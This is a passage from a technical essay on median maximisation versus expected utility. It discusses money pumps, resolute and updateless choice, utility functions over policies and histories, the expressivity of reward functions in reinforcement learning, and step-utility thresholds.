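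The agent assigns a value of 10 to a plan that pays 10 with probability 0.36 and otherwise nothing, even though the plan's overall median is 0. With more stages, the chance of winning can be much lower and the assigned value still 10. Suppose the agent gets 10 only if it passes ten independent tests, each with a 0.6 chance of success. It has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing them all, yet the median of medians is 10 because it is likely to pass each one. A median of medians can also undervalue a likely gain. If the agent has a 0.4 chance of winning 10 and, if it loses, a second 0.4 chance, it wins with probability 0.64. The overall median is then 10, but the median of medians is 0.

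So the agent's valuation depends on how the uncertainty unfolds, even when the final probabilities stay the same. In Hammond's terms, it keeps consistency and gives up consequentialism. A trader can also exploit this. Suppose the agent holds a ticket with a 0.6 per cent chance of paying 10, decided in one draw, which it values at 0. The trader offers to reveal the result in ten stages instead, for a fee of 9. The agent would value the staged ticket at 10, or 1 after the fee, so it accepts. It has paid 9 without changing its chances of winning. If the agent cares intrinsically about when it learns things, the fee may be worth paying, but a concern with medians gives it no reason to care about that.

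The recursive rule suits problems in which the periods are fixed and the agent cares about how each period looks from the one before. It is not a method for maximising the overall median. An agent with that aim has to take B in our tree, so after a good roll it needs a reason other than the recursive rule to choose B.

### Choosing one policy for everything

Houshalter and Armstrong apply the median to whole policies because they saw that deciding step by step would cause problems. In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter calls a naive version of the median rule unworkable because the agent might make inconsistent decisions at different times. In the tree, the best-median policy is "take B after a good roll". Choosing a policy in this way is the same as resolute choice. The policy helps the agent only if the agent still follows it when A is on offer.

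If the agent does follow the policy, no money pump works on it. Suppose one policy leaves the agent at least 1 worse off than another, however things turn out. The worse policy's median is then at least 1 lower, so it can't be the policy with the best median. This argument applies to both of the pumps above.

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that the agent might still be inconsistent across situations, even if it makes only one decision in each. His example used abstract outcomes, but it also works with A and B. In a *direct* situation, the agent chooses between them. In a *risky* situation, it gets what it chose with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets 0. The direct situation arises with probability 0.375 and the risky one with 0.625.

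A median maximiser that takes each situation separately picks A in the direct one and B in the risky one, and would pay 1 for either pick. Picking B in the direct situation and A in the risky one would give it the same overall lottery for free: 10 with probability 0.225, 5 with probability 0.375, and otherwise 0. The lotteries match because each pick has the same overall chance of taking effect (0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375).

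The objection works against an agent that considers one situation at a time, but not against the agent Armstrong proposed, which compares whole policies. The policy without fees has a median of 5 and the policy with fees has a median of 4, so Armstrong's agent chooses the policy without fees.

Armstrong claimed only that money pumps are "almost" no longer an issue for such an agent. The qualification is needed because a policy of taking B after a good roll and throwing away 1 after a bad roll still has a median of 5, so a median maximiser could choose it. On a finite menu, there is always a best-median policy that no other policy dominates, because any policy that dominated a best-median policy would have at least as high a median. But the agent needs a tie-breaking rule to find it.

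Another commenter objected that choosing a policy once fixes nothing, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem already applies to single choices. The commenter is right about the theorem. Armstrong replied that people may accept the axiom because they find it plausible in itself or because they fear money pumps. Choosing a policy once removes the second reason, which he considered the important one.

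The first reason still has some force. Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of expected utility, which *On The Independence Axiom* discusses, is much like the coin-toss argument: if one result of an experiment would make an option more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. In our tree, A looks better than B after a good roll, and after a bad roll it makes no difference which one the agent had planned to take. Yet the agent with the best-median policy plans to take B. Nobody can exploit this to take its money, but the agent still has to explain why the roll doesn't give it a reason to plan on A.

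### The link with updateless decision theory

Choosing policies in advance is also the central idea of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai set out on LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent works out which mapping from observations to actions is best, judged by what it believed before observing anything. It then follows that mapping, even after learning that some of the possibilities that made it good did not happen.

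The theory's supporters are motivated by problems that don't involve medians. In one of them, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The driver is an excellent judge of character, and will take the traveller to town only if she is going to pay him 100 on arrival. Once she is in town, paying looks like a pure loss, so a traveller who decides one step at a time would not pay. The driver knows this and leaves her behind, even if she is sophisticated and correctly predicts that she won't pay. An updateless traveller would pay, so the driver takes her to town and she lives.

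Houshalter claimed a similar advantage for his proposal in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put 1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave an open box containing 1,000. Houshalter points out that the agent with the best-median policy takes only the closed box. It does so mainly because it chooses a policy, rather than because it maximises the median. If the predictor is right with probability p, the policy of taking one box has the higher median whenever p is above 0.5, and the higher mean whenever p is above 0.5005.

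Whether an agent chooses whole policies or single actions is a separate question from how it scores the resulting lotteries. In Dai's original theory, the agent chooses policies and, at least provisionally, scores them by expected utility. Houshalter and Armstrong also have the agent choose policies, but score them by the median.

*On The Independence Axiom* links the two questions more closely. It quotes Scott Garrabrant's observation that the axiom systems for utility he knows of assume updating. After seeing a coin land heads, the agent is supposed to care only about the worlds in which it landed heads. The post equates this assumption with independence and infers that updateless agents violate the axiom. One commenter disagreed, arguing that an updateless agent may seem to violate independence in its individual actions but can still obey the axiom in choosing its policy.

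The commenter seems to be right. An updateless agent that ranks policies by expected utility satisfies independence over the lotteries those policies yield. Being updateless lets an agent violate the axiom without being money-pumped, but doesn't require it to.

### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

The argument now depends on whether it is rational for the resolute agent, after a good roll, to take a sure 5 over a lottery with a median of 10. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could do this and argues that none of them makes it rational. The six accounts apply to a median maximiser as follows.

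- *It acts against its preference.* The agent prefers A but takes B because it planned to. Gustafsson replies that its preferences are supposed to cover everything it cares about, so that taking B is simply irrational. The plan was better than having no plan, but having no plan is no longer the alternative. The alternative is A.
- *It changes its preference.* On adopting the plan, the agent comes to prefer B. If it can escape exploitation only by getting rid of its original preferences, says Gustafsson, that is a point against those preferences.
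- *It loses the ability to deviate.* Having planned to take B, the agent can no longer take A. Gustafsson finds this an implausible view of what a plan does. Where an agent really can bind itself, binding is a further option that belongs in the tree, and a trader can attach a cost to it.
- *It has a higher-order preference for steadfastness.* The agent prefers A, but also prefers to be the kind of agent that keeps its plans. Gustafsson answers that its overall preferences should already include this.
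- *It cares about having kept the plan.* For this agent, "5, having kept the plan" is a better outcome than a gamble on "10, having broken it". Gustafsson asks why it should care. Its reasons for making the plan have lapsed, and the bare fact that it once made the plan is like a sunk cost.
- *It keeps the plan unless it prefers not to.* This helps an agent that is indifferent or can't compare its options. It is no use here, because the agent strictly prefers A.

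His strongest point is probably about changing preferences. A defender of the median wants to show that a median maximiser can avoid exploitation, but an agent that stops maximising the median of future outcomes may seem a poor example of one.

The obvious reply is that the agent never had the preference Gustafsson attributes to it, because it cares about the median of the lottery that its whole policy yields. By that standard, B is better than A both before and after the roll, since the policy and its lottery stay the same. On this view, the agent neither changes its preference nor acts against it. It would choose A over B if that choice were the whole problem, but here the choice is only part of a larger tree.

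Gustafsson's answer relies on a further principle, which he calls *decision-tree separability*: the rational status of the options at a choice point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. It is close to what Hammond called consistency. Given this principle, the branch in which the die came up 7 to 10 is irrelevant after a good roll, and the agent has to compare A with B on their own.

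*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a reply written from the updateless point of view, rejects the principle. It notes that Gustafsson's case against resolute choice depends on separability, and argues that an agent must give up separability to succeed in some decision problems. The stranded traveller faces one of these problems. She never gets to town if she is someone who, once there, would consider only what she can still affect.

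This is a good reason to doubt that separability holds in every problem, but it supports the median maximiser less than it might seem to. The traveller got the ride because she was disposed to pay, so what she does in town is connected with what happened in the desert. Nobody in our tree predicts the agent's choice. The die would have fallen the same way whatever the agent chose, and the payoff after a bad roll would have been 0 in any case. A defender of the median must hold that a branch can matter even when nothing in it depends on the agent's choice.

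Machina defended roughly this position in 1989. He argued that an agent that violates independence should not be made to consider only what is still possible, because its preferences were never separable across branches. On this view, a risk the agent has already taken can affect what it should do now. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The coin lands in Abigail's favour. If the mother now considered only her remaining options, she would prefer another toss to giving Abigail the treat, and then another after that. She sensibly gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance.

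Gustafsson accepts that the mother is rational but offers a different explanation. She cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat without one" are different outcomes for her. Once we distinguish these outcomes, she has no need to look back at closed branches. This seems a better account of the mother, but it makes the median maximiser harder to defend. The median maximiser has no comparable concern, since the fact that the die might have come up 9 doesn't make receiving 5 or 10 coins any fairer.

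A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* raised another drawback of resolute choice, which is that the agent's behaviour depends on when it fixed its plan. Suppose two median maximisers with the same beliefs and the same money both have to choose between A and B. The one that made its plan before the roll takes B, while the one that began planning only after the roll takes A. An updateless agent can reduce this arbitrariness by always reasoning from its earliest standpoint, but it then has to define that standpoint. An expected-utility maximiser in this tree would make the same choice whether it planned before or after the roll.

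The defender of resolute choice can still say, as the post's author does, that people often follow through on commitments that have become disadvantageous, and that we don't usually call them irrational for it. That seems fair. Gustafsson's objections show that the median maximiser must reject separability and what this commits it to, but someone who has already rejected independence may be willing to accept that.

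A participant in another LessWrong discussion of money pumps raised a different doubt by asking for a case in which an agent avoids a pump by being updateless and can't equally well be described as having changed its preferences. Our tree isn't such a case. If u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with u(5) above 0.6 would plan to take B, refuse to pay the trader, and take B after a good roll, as the resolute median maximiser does. No utility function that increases with money fits the sophisticated agent, because it paid 1 to end up with less in every case.

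## How can any policy be described as maximising a utility function?

Any policy in any decision problem, including the sophisticated agent's, can be described as maximising a utility function if we can choose the function's input. So far, utility functions have assigned scores to sums of money, but they can also assign scores to whole policies or to *histories*. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run of a decision problem.

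### A utility function over policies

The shortest construction defines the utility U(π) of each policy π as the median of the lottery that π yields. The policy with the highest U is then the policy with the highest median. In the last section's tree, "take A after a good roll" has a U of 0 and "take B after a good roll" has a U of 5. The construction uses no special property of medians, so it works for every objective.

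Using a policy's median as its utility U can fail to describe a median maximiser if the agent may pick its policy at random. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the utility of a random draw is the average of the utilities of the things drawn, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and takes A on heads and a sure 0 on tails. A has a median of 10, so the average of the two medians is 5. But the coin toss gives only a 0.3 chance of getting 10, so its median is 0. If the only alternative is a sure 4, an agent that averages U tosses the coin and a median maximiser takes the 4.

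We can repair the construction by treating "toss a coin between A and a sure 0" as a separate policy with a U of 0. We then have to give every randomised policy its own value of U, but we never have to average those values.

The difference is smaller if the agent can also choose A itself. Randomising between policies never gives a higher median than the best policy has, because each policy, and therefore any mixture of them, reaches any level above that median with probability below one half. So a median maximiser never needs to randomise, but it may be indifferent to doing so. For example, choosing A with probability 0.9 and a sure 5 otherwise gives 10 with probability 0.54, so the median is still 10. The average of the medians is 9.5, so an agent that averages U strictly prefers A to this mixture.

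### A utility function over histories

The best-known construction assigns a utility to each history. Rohin Shah uses it in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* to argue that all behaviour fits expected-utility maximisation. For any deterministic policy π, let U(h) be 1 if every action in history h is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always produces a matching history, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. If a policy has some chance of reaching a situation where it departs from π, its expected utility is less than 1. So the only policies that maximise U are π and those that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

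For the policy "take B after a good roll", the function looks like this:

| History | U | Probability if the agent takes B | Probability if the agent takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad roll, gets 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good roll, takes B, gets 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Good roll, takes A, gets 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Good roll, takes A, gets 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Before the roll, taking B has an expected utility of 1 and taking A has 0.4. After a good roll, B still has 1 but A has 0, so an agent with this utility function still wants to take B. In Gustafsson's terms, it cares about having kept the plan.

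If the agent ever deviates from π, U is 0 whatever it does next, so it becomes indifferent between its remaining options. Shah's version avoids this by scoring each action separately, giving 1 if π would take that action given the history so far and 0 if not. When every run has the same number of steps, following π gives the highest total, and an agent that has deviated still gains by returning to π.

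Others noticed before Shah that such functions exist. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* credits them and gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature's utility function might return 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* starts from a single observed history and notes that the agent could have a utility function that rates this history above all others. That history doesn't show what the agent would have done if the die had fallen differently, but Shah's construction covers those cases too because it starts from the whole policy.

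### Policies that randomise

Suppose the agent's policy is to choose between A and B at random after a good roll. We could set U to 1 whenever the agent takes only actions the policy allows. The policy then scores 1, but so do "always take A" and "always take B".

Under any utility function over histories, a randomised policy can tie for best but can't be the only best policy. Following a randomised policy amounts to drawing one of several deterministic (non-randomised) policies and then following it, so the randomised policy's expected utility is an average of theirs. An average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals the largest term only if every policy that might be drawn is equally good.

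Skalse and Abate make the same point about rock, paper, scissors in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). No reward function of the usual kind makes playing each move with equal probability the unique optimum.

This limit matters little for a median maximiser, because it never needs to randomise. It does matter for the mother in Machina's example, who strictly prefers tossing a coin to decide which child gets a treat to giving it to either child outright. But if the toss is itself an action and the history records the result, "toss, then follow the coin" is a deterministic policy, and Shah's construction makes it the only optimal policy.

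### A constant utility function

Let U be 7 for every outcome. Every policy then has an expected utility of 7, so every policy maximises U. This works on every menu and for randomised policies, and U need only be defined over sums of money.

If ties count as maximising, every option a median maximiser chooses maximises a single utility function over outcomes, but so does every option it rejects. The function gives A and B the same expected utility, although the agent strictly prefers A.

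We therefore have to say what a utility function must match. It might only have to rank the chosen policy among the best, which a constant function always does. It might have to rank that policy above all others, as Shah's construction does for deterministic policies. Or it might have to reproduce the agent's whole ranking of policies, including ties.

### What the utility function may depend on

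Restricting what a utility function can take into account reduces the range of policies it can match. The table lists these restrictions from loosest to strictest. "Final outcome" means the situation at the end, such as how much money the agent has.

| What the utility function depends on | Deterministic policies it can make the only best ones | Does it always reproduce the median's ranking of policies? |
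|---|---|---|
| The policy | Any | Yes |
| The history | Any, up to situations that never arise | No |
| A sum of rewards for single steps | Those that choose by the present state alone, with the same exception | No |
| The final outcome | Only some of those | No |

A sum of rewards is less restrictive than a function of the final outcome. We can express any utility of the final outcome as a sum of rewards by rewarding each step for the change it makes in the utility of the agent's current position. These rewards add up to the utility at the end minus the utility at the start. A sum of rewards can also favour one route over another to the same end, which a function of the final outcome cannot do.

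Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derive this ordering from axioms. They first apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over histories, which gives every history a utility of its own. They then add one of three further conditions, each stronger than the one before:

- *Memorylessness*: the agent's preferences between possible futures depend on its present state, not on how it got there. The utility of a history is then a reward for the first step plus a positive multiple of the utility of the rest.
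- *Additivity*: changing what happened earlier never alters a comparison, even when the later part is only one branch of a larger lottery. The multiple is then always 1, and utility is a plain sum of rewards.
- *Path-obliviousness*: only the starting and final states matter. Utility is then the value of the final state minus the value of the starting state.

Chess satisfies path-obliviousness, since only the result counts. Gymnastics doesn't, because the judges score the whole routine.

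### What only a utility over policies can do

Only the loosest kind of utility function can reproduce the median's full ranking. We can prove this with the direct and risky situations from the last section. In each, the agent's pick has an overall 0.375 chance of taking effect.

| Pick in the direct situation | Pick in the risky situation | Chance of 10 | Chance of 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
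| A | A | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 0.225 | 0.375 | 5 |
| B | A | 0.225 | 0.375 | 5 |
| B | B | 0 | 0.75 | 5 |

A median maximiser is indifferent between the last three policies and ranks the first, which picks A in both situations, below them. Each history contains only one of the two situations, so a policy's expected utility is the sum of a contribution from its pick in the direct situation and one from its pick in the risky situation. If the last three policies have equal expected utility, switching from B to A makes no difference to expected utility in either situation. The first policy must then have the same expected utility as the other three, which contradicts the median maximiser's ranking.

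Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove a closely related result in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should pursue in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards. One of these objectives scores a policy 1 if it makes a certain history happen with probability at least one half, and 0 otherwise. To represent this objective, a utility function over histories would have to value that history above the rest, so it would favour raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas the objective is indifferent to the increase. A median maximiser is also indifferent to it when there are only two possible outcomes, because it cares only whether the better one has a probability of at least one half.

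A utility function over policies is more general than the median requires. It could give different values to two policies that differ only in a situation the agent never reaches, whereas the median depends only on the lottery a policy yields. Subramani and colleagues treat functions of the lottery over histories as a separate class, more expressive than functions of histories but less expressive than functions of policies. They study only policies that choose actions based only on the present state, and they warn that some of their results would change for policies that depend on the past.

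Even a utility function over policies can't represent every ranking. Suppose the agent breaks ties between equal medians by comparing means, and any sum of money is possible. For every number m, some lotteries have a median of m but different means. A utility function would need a separate interval of values for each m, and there are too many values of m for the intervals to fit on the number line without overlapping. This ranking is lexicographic, and Subramani and colleagues note that some lexicographic rankings can't be represented numerically. With finitely many policies, a utility function always exists, because we can number the policies from worst to best.

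Even if every policy is given a number, there may be no best policy. In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez study agents that have several kinds of reward, and score each policy by a utility function of the expected totals. In one of their examples, one action earns one unit of the first reward and another earns one unit of the second. The utility grows without limit as the two expected totals approach each other, but is 0 when they are equal. Randomising more evenly between the actions therefore raises the utility until the probabilities are exactly equal, so no policy is best. They prove that if the utility function is continuous, there is a best policy for any given starting state. The median isn't continuous, but if there are finitely many outcomes it takes only finitely many values,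 so some policy attains the highest.

### Turning utilities into rewards

A reward function gives the agent a reward at every step, while a utility function over histories gives one score to the whole run. The two are equivalent if the number of steps is fixed and rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far, as Armstrong proves in *Utility versus Reward function*. To turn rewards into a utility, we add up the rewards along each history. To turn a utility into rewards, we choose any reference policy and reward each step by how much it changes the expected utility of following that policy from then on. These rewards add up to the final utility minus the reference policy's expected utility at the start, which the agent can't affect.

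The second method can fail if the agent may run forever. In Armstrong's example, the agent repeatedly picks one of two actions, and its utility is 1 if it only ever picks the first and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy always picks the second action, the expected utility of following it is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing about what to do. A reference policy that always picks the first action fixes this example, because the agent then receives a single penalty when it first picks the second action. But if future rewards are discounted, the penalty has to be larger the later the agent first picks the second action, and it grows without limit.

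Some utility functions can't be written as a sum of rewards, whichever reference policy is used. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent picks the first action infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. If a sum of rewards equalled this utility, the running total would approach 1 whenever the agent picked only the first action from some point on, and 0 whenever it picked only the second. An agent could therefore pick the first action until the total passed 2/3, then the second until it fell below 1/3, and repeat this for ever. It would pick the first action infinitely often, so its utility would be 1, but the running total would never settle at 1.

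### What ordinary rewards can express

Reinforcement learning normally uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Such a reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy chooses actions from the current state alone. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define a reward that is +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This is Shah's construction with states in place of histories.

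Markov rewards cannot always express a requirement that is more than a single policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some sets of acceptable policies, some rankings of policies and some rankings of histories cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but if all four are optimal, so is any policy that goes north in one square and east in the next. A utility function over histories can express this task by giving 1 to every history whose moves are all in the same direction and 0 to the rest.

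Another of their examples has the same structure as the direct and risky situations, with two states, two actions and three acceptable policies out of four. If Markov rewards give those three the same value, they must give the fourth that value too, but they can place all three above the fourth if the three may differ in value. In our case, a small penalty for each choice of A puts "B in both" first, the two mixed policies next and "A in both" last. This ranks the three best-median policies above the other one, but it also creates preferences among the three that a median maximiser doesn't have.

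A third, weaker example comes from Abel and colleagues, who ask for a policy that takes a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can enforce that. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues treat preferences between policies as preferences between the distributions over outcomes that the policies produce. On that view, nobody could prefer one of two policies that differ only in an unreachable state. None of the objectives considered here can rank one such policy above the other either, because they all rank lotteries.

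To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets at each setting with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. At nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The results show that failures aren't limited to contrived examples. But because the environments were tiny and the sets were random, they don't show how often failures would affect tasks people care about.

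Using several rewards at once removes part of the limitation. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. A policy counts as acceptable if it earns at least a set minimum of each component. Suppose we want the agent to choose A in one of the two situations and B in the other, but it doesn't matter which. One component can count choices of A and the other choices of B, with a minimum of 0.3 expected choices for each. Both mixed policies meet these minimums, but "A in both" earns none of the second component and "B in both" earns none of the first.

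Utility functions over final outcomes are the most restrictive kind. No utility function over money makes "A in the direct situation, B in the risky one" the only best policy, even though it has the best median. Its lottery is an even mixture of the lotteries from "A in both" and "B in both", so its expected utility is the average of theirs and cannot be higher than both. Markov rewards can make it the only best policy, as long as the state records which situation the agent is in.

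### Was Houshalter right?

Houshalter's critics were right that every policy maximises some utility function. Shah's construction finds one for any deterministic policy, and a constant function works for any other. Houshalter was also right that no single non-constant utility function over outcomes matches a median maximiser in every decision problem. Constant functions are excluded here because they match no strict preference. The two sides differ over whether the utility function may change from one problem to the next.

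Letting the utility function score histories doesn't refute Houshalter unless the histories also record the odds. If the chance of a good roll in the tree rises from 0.6 to 0.9, taking A gives 10 with probability 0.54, so the best-median policy changes from B to A. The possible histories stay the same. For any utility function over them, A's advantage over B in expected utility is the chance of a good roll multiplied by A's advantage after a good roll. Changing that chance changes the size of the advantage but not its sign, so no single function makes B strictly better in the first tree and A strictly better in the second. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task may be expressible by a Markov reward function in each of several environments, but not by the same function in all of them.

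The utility over policies matches the median maximiser in both trees only because it gives the same instruction different values. "Take A after a good roll" has a U of 0 in the first tree and 10 in the second. U is a function of the lottery, and it is simply the median rule. Houshalter had no reason to deny that such a function exists, since *Against Expected Utility* proposes one that scores probability distributions.

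In the comments on *Against Expected Utility*, one of Houshalter's critics defined a utility function more strictly, as an encoding of the actions a rational agent would take in hypothetical scenarios. The critic added that humans are too inconsistent across such scenarios to have one. The two trees are such scenarios, and no function over money or over these histories encodes the median maximiser's choices in both. By the critic's definition, a median maximiser therefore has no utility function, as Houshalter had said, but the two still disagreed about whether that makes the agent irrational.

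Armstrong claimed only that a utility function "almost certainly" exists for the best-median policy once the agent has chosen it. One certainly exists if the policy is deterministic and the function may score histories. The "almost" is needed if the function may score only outcomes, because of policies like "A in the direct situation, B in the risky one".

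## Which utility function over outcomes selects the best-median policy?

On a finite menu, a utility function over outcomes can always lead the agent to a best-median policy, but it can't single out every such policy. Let m* be the highest median on the menu. The *step utility* at m* is 1 for every outcome at or above m* and 0 for every outcome below it. Its expected value is the chance of getting at least m*, so an agent that maximises it picks a policy for which that chance is highest, and any such policy is a best-median policy.

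### The threshold result

Some policy on the menu has the highest median, m*, so its outcome is at least m* with probability one half or more. A policy that maximises the chance of reaching at least m* must do so with at least that probability, so its median is also at least m*. Its median must then be exactly m*, because no policy on the menu has a higher one.

Of the three lotteries in the first section, Safe pays 49, Likely pays 64 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and Long shot pays 900 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 9. The highest median is 64. The chance of getting at least 64 is 0 for Safe, 0.6 for Likely and 0.1 for Long shot, so the step utility at 64 selects Likely, as the median rule does.

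If only one policy has a median of m*, it is the only policy that maximises the step utility. Every other policy has a median below m*, so it reaches m* with probability below one half.

A step utility is an odd way to value money, since it treats 900 as no better than 64 and 49 as no better than 0. We can remove this oddity by adding a small term that rises with the outcome:

u(x) = s(x) + εg(x).

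Here s is the step utility, g is a strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and ε is a small positive number. Let δ be the gap between the best-median policy's chance of reaching m* and the highest such chance among policies with lower medians. The expected value of g differs by at most 1 between any two policies, so the new term can't change the choice if ε is smaller than δ. In the example, δ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. With ε = 0.4 and g(x) = x/900, the expected utilities are about 0.02 for Safe, 0.62 for Likely and 0.14 for Long shot. An agent with this utility function always prefers more money to less and still chooses Likely.

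The menu has to be finite. If it offers every sum below 10 for certain, there is no highest median at which to set the threshold. Even when there is a highest median, the gap δ can shrink to zero. Suppose one lottery pays 10 with probability one half and otherwise pays 0, and the menu also contains an infinite sequence of other lotteries. These pay 10 with a probability that approaches one half without reaching it, and otherwise pay 9. The step utility at 10 selects the first lottery, but for any positive ε, some lottery in the sequence has a higher expected u than the first.

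### When several policies share the highest median

The converse of the threshold result is false, because a best-median policy need not maximise the step utility. Consider one lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and another that pays 10 with probability 0.9, where both otherwise pay 0. Both have a median of 10, so a median maximiser is indifferent between them. Any utility function that values 10 above 0, including the step utility at 10, selects only the second, because it is more likely to pay 10.

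When several policies share the highest median, the step utility selects one that is most likely to reach it. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) proposes the same tie-breaking rule for quantiles in general. Its procedure keeps the policies with the highest value of a chosen quantile, then keeps only those least likely to end below that value, and repeats both steps with a higher quantile.

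This rule can give strange results. Suppose one lottery pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and another pays 10 with probability 0.55 and otherwise 9. Both have a median of 10, but the step utility selects the first, giving up a guarantee of at least 9 for an extra 0.05 chance of 10. The increasing term can correct this. Since the medians are equal, ε can be as large as we like, and with g(x) = x/10, any ε above about 0.14 switches the choice to the second lottery.

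The increasing term also rules out the wasteful policy from the discussion of money pumps, which takes B after a good roll and throws away 1 after a bad one. A median maximiser could adopt that policy because the waste doesn't change the median. The step utility at 5 also allows it, since the policy reaches 5 with probability 0.6 with or without the waste. An agent with strictly increasing utility never chooses a policy that another policy on the menu dominates. If ε is also smaller than δ, the agent chooses a best-median policy that wastes nothing.

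According to Rostek, the best option under a quantile rule is unique for typical payoffs. This gives less assurance of a unique best policy when the agent chooses between policies with several steps. Such policies often lead to the same final outcomes with different probabilities, so their medians can easily coincide.

The best-median policy can also depend on the convention for exact halves, as in this example from *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016), with sums of money filled in. A fair coin pays 10 or 0, and the alternative pays 5 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The alternative's median is 5 under either convention. If ties resolve upwards, the coin's median is 10, so the threshold is 10, which the coin reaches with probability 0.5 and the alternative with probability 0.4. If ties resolve downwards, the coin's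 median is 0, so the threshold is 5, which the coin reaches with probability 0.5 and the alternative with certainty. A step utility at the highest median therefore selects the best-median option in both cases, which is the coin under the first convention and the alternative under the second.

### A different threshold for every menu

The step utility depends on m*, and m* depends on the menu. In the choice between A (10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0) and B (a sure 5), the highest median is 10. Mixing both options with a sure 0 lowers the highest median to 5.

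| Menu | Threshold | Chance of reaching it with A | Chance of reaching it with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A or B, each mixed with a sure 0 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

Neither threshold works for the other menu. With the threshold at 5, an agent choosing between the unmixed lotteries would take B. With the threshold at 10, an agent choosing between the mixtures would take the one containing A. As shown earlier, a utility function with u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1 must have u(5) below 0.6 to fit the first choice and above 0.6 to fit the second. The step utility with its threshold at 10 sets u(5) to 0, and the one with its threshold at 5 sets it to 1.

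Even on one menu, the step utility reliably identifies only the top policy. Suppose we add a sure 8 to the menu with the two mixtures. The highest median is now 8, and an agent with the step utility at 8 takes the sure 8. If we then withdraw that option and the agent keeps the same utility function, it takes A's mixture, which has a 0.36 chance of reaching 8, while B's has none. A median maximiser would take B's mixture, because its median is 5 and A's is 0.

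We can also describe the trouble with deciding one step at a time in terms of the threshold's dependence on the menu. Before the die roll in our tree, the best-median policy is to take B after a good roll, so the threshold is 5. An agent that keeps the step utility at 5 will still take B after a good roll, because B reaches 5 for certain and A reaches it with probability 0.6. It doesn't need to remember its plan or care about having kept it. The naive median maximiser goes wrong by recalculating the threshold after the roll, when the menu is only A and B. The threshold rises to 10, so the agent takes A.

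This makes the resolute agent look more ordinary than when we described it as caring whether it had kept its plan. But Gustafsson's question remains, since the threshold is 5 rather than 10 only because of a bad roll that didn't happen.

### Targets instead of utilities

Manski's other rule, maximising the probability of an outcome above a fixed critical level, is expected-utility maximisation with a step utility whose threshold stays at that level. A median maximiser instead fixes the probability at one half and looks for the highest level it can reach with that probability. For any one finite menu of policies, we can choose a critical level that leads the step-utility maximiser to a policy the median maximiser would accept. If the menu changes and the critical level stays the same, the two may choose different policies.

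Robert Bordley and Marco LiCalzi extended the idea of a critical level in 2000, in what is now known as target-based decision analysis. Their agent wants to meet a target but may be unsure what the target is. Suppose the target T is random and independent of the lottery. If the lottery yields x, the agent meets the target with probability P(T ≤ x). Its overall chance of success is the average of P(T ≤ x) over the lottery's outcomes. But this is just expected utility, with

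u(x) = P(T ≤ x).

Conversely, any utility function over finitely many outcomes is the cumulative distribution of some target, provided it never falls as outcomes improve and runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The agent in the first section had utilities of 3/30 for 9, 7/30 for 49 and 8/30 for 64. It behaves as if its target were at most 9 with probability 3/30, at most 49 with probability 7/30, at most 64 with probability 8/30, and otherwise between 64 and 900. Safe then meets the target with probability 7/30, which equals the expected utility we found earlier.

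If the target is always above 0 and at most 10, then for the choices between A and B, u(5) is the probability that the target is 5 or less. An agent that puts this probability below 0.6 picks A from both menus, and one that puts it above 0.6 picks B from both. The agent never reverses as long as its uncertainty about the target stays the same from one menu to the next. A median maximiser is certain of its target, but it reverses because the target is 10 on one menu and 5 on the other. A target that depends on the menu is not absurd, since people often adjust their ambitions to what they can get, but it no longer gives a single utility function.

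### Finding the threshold

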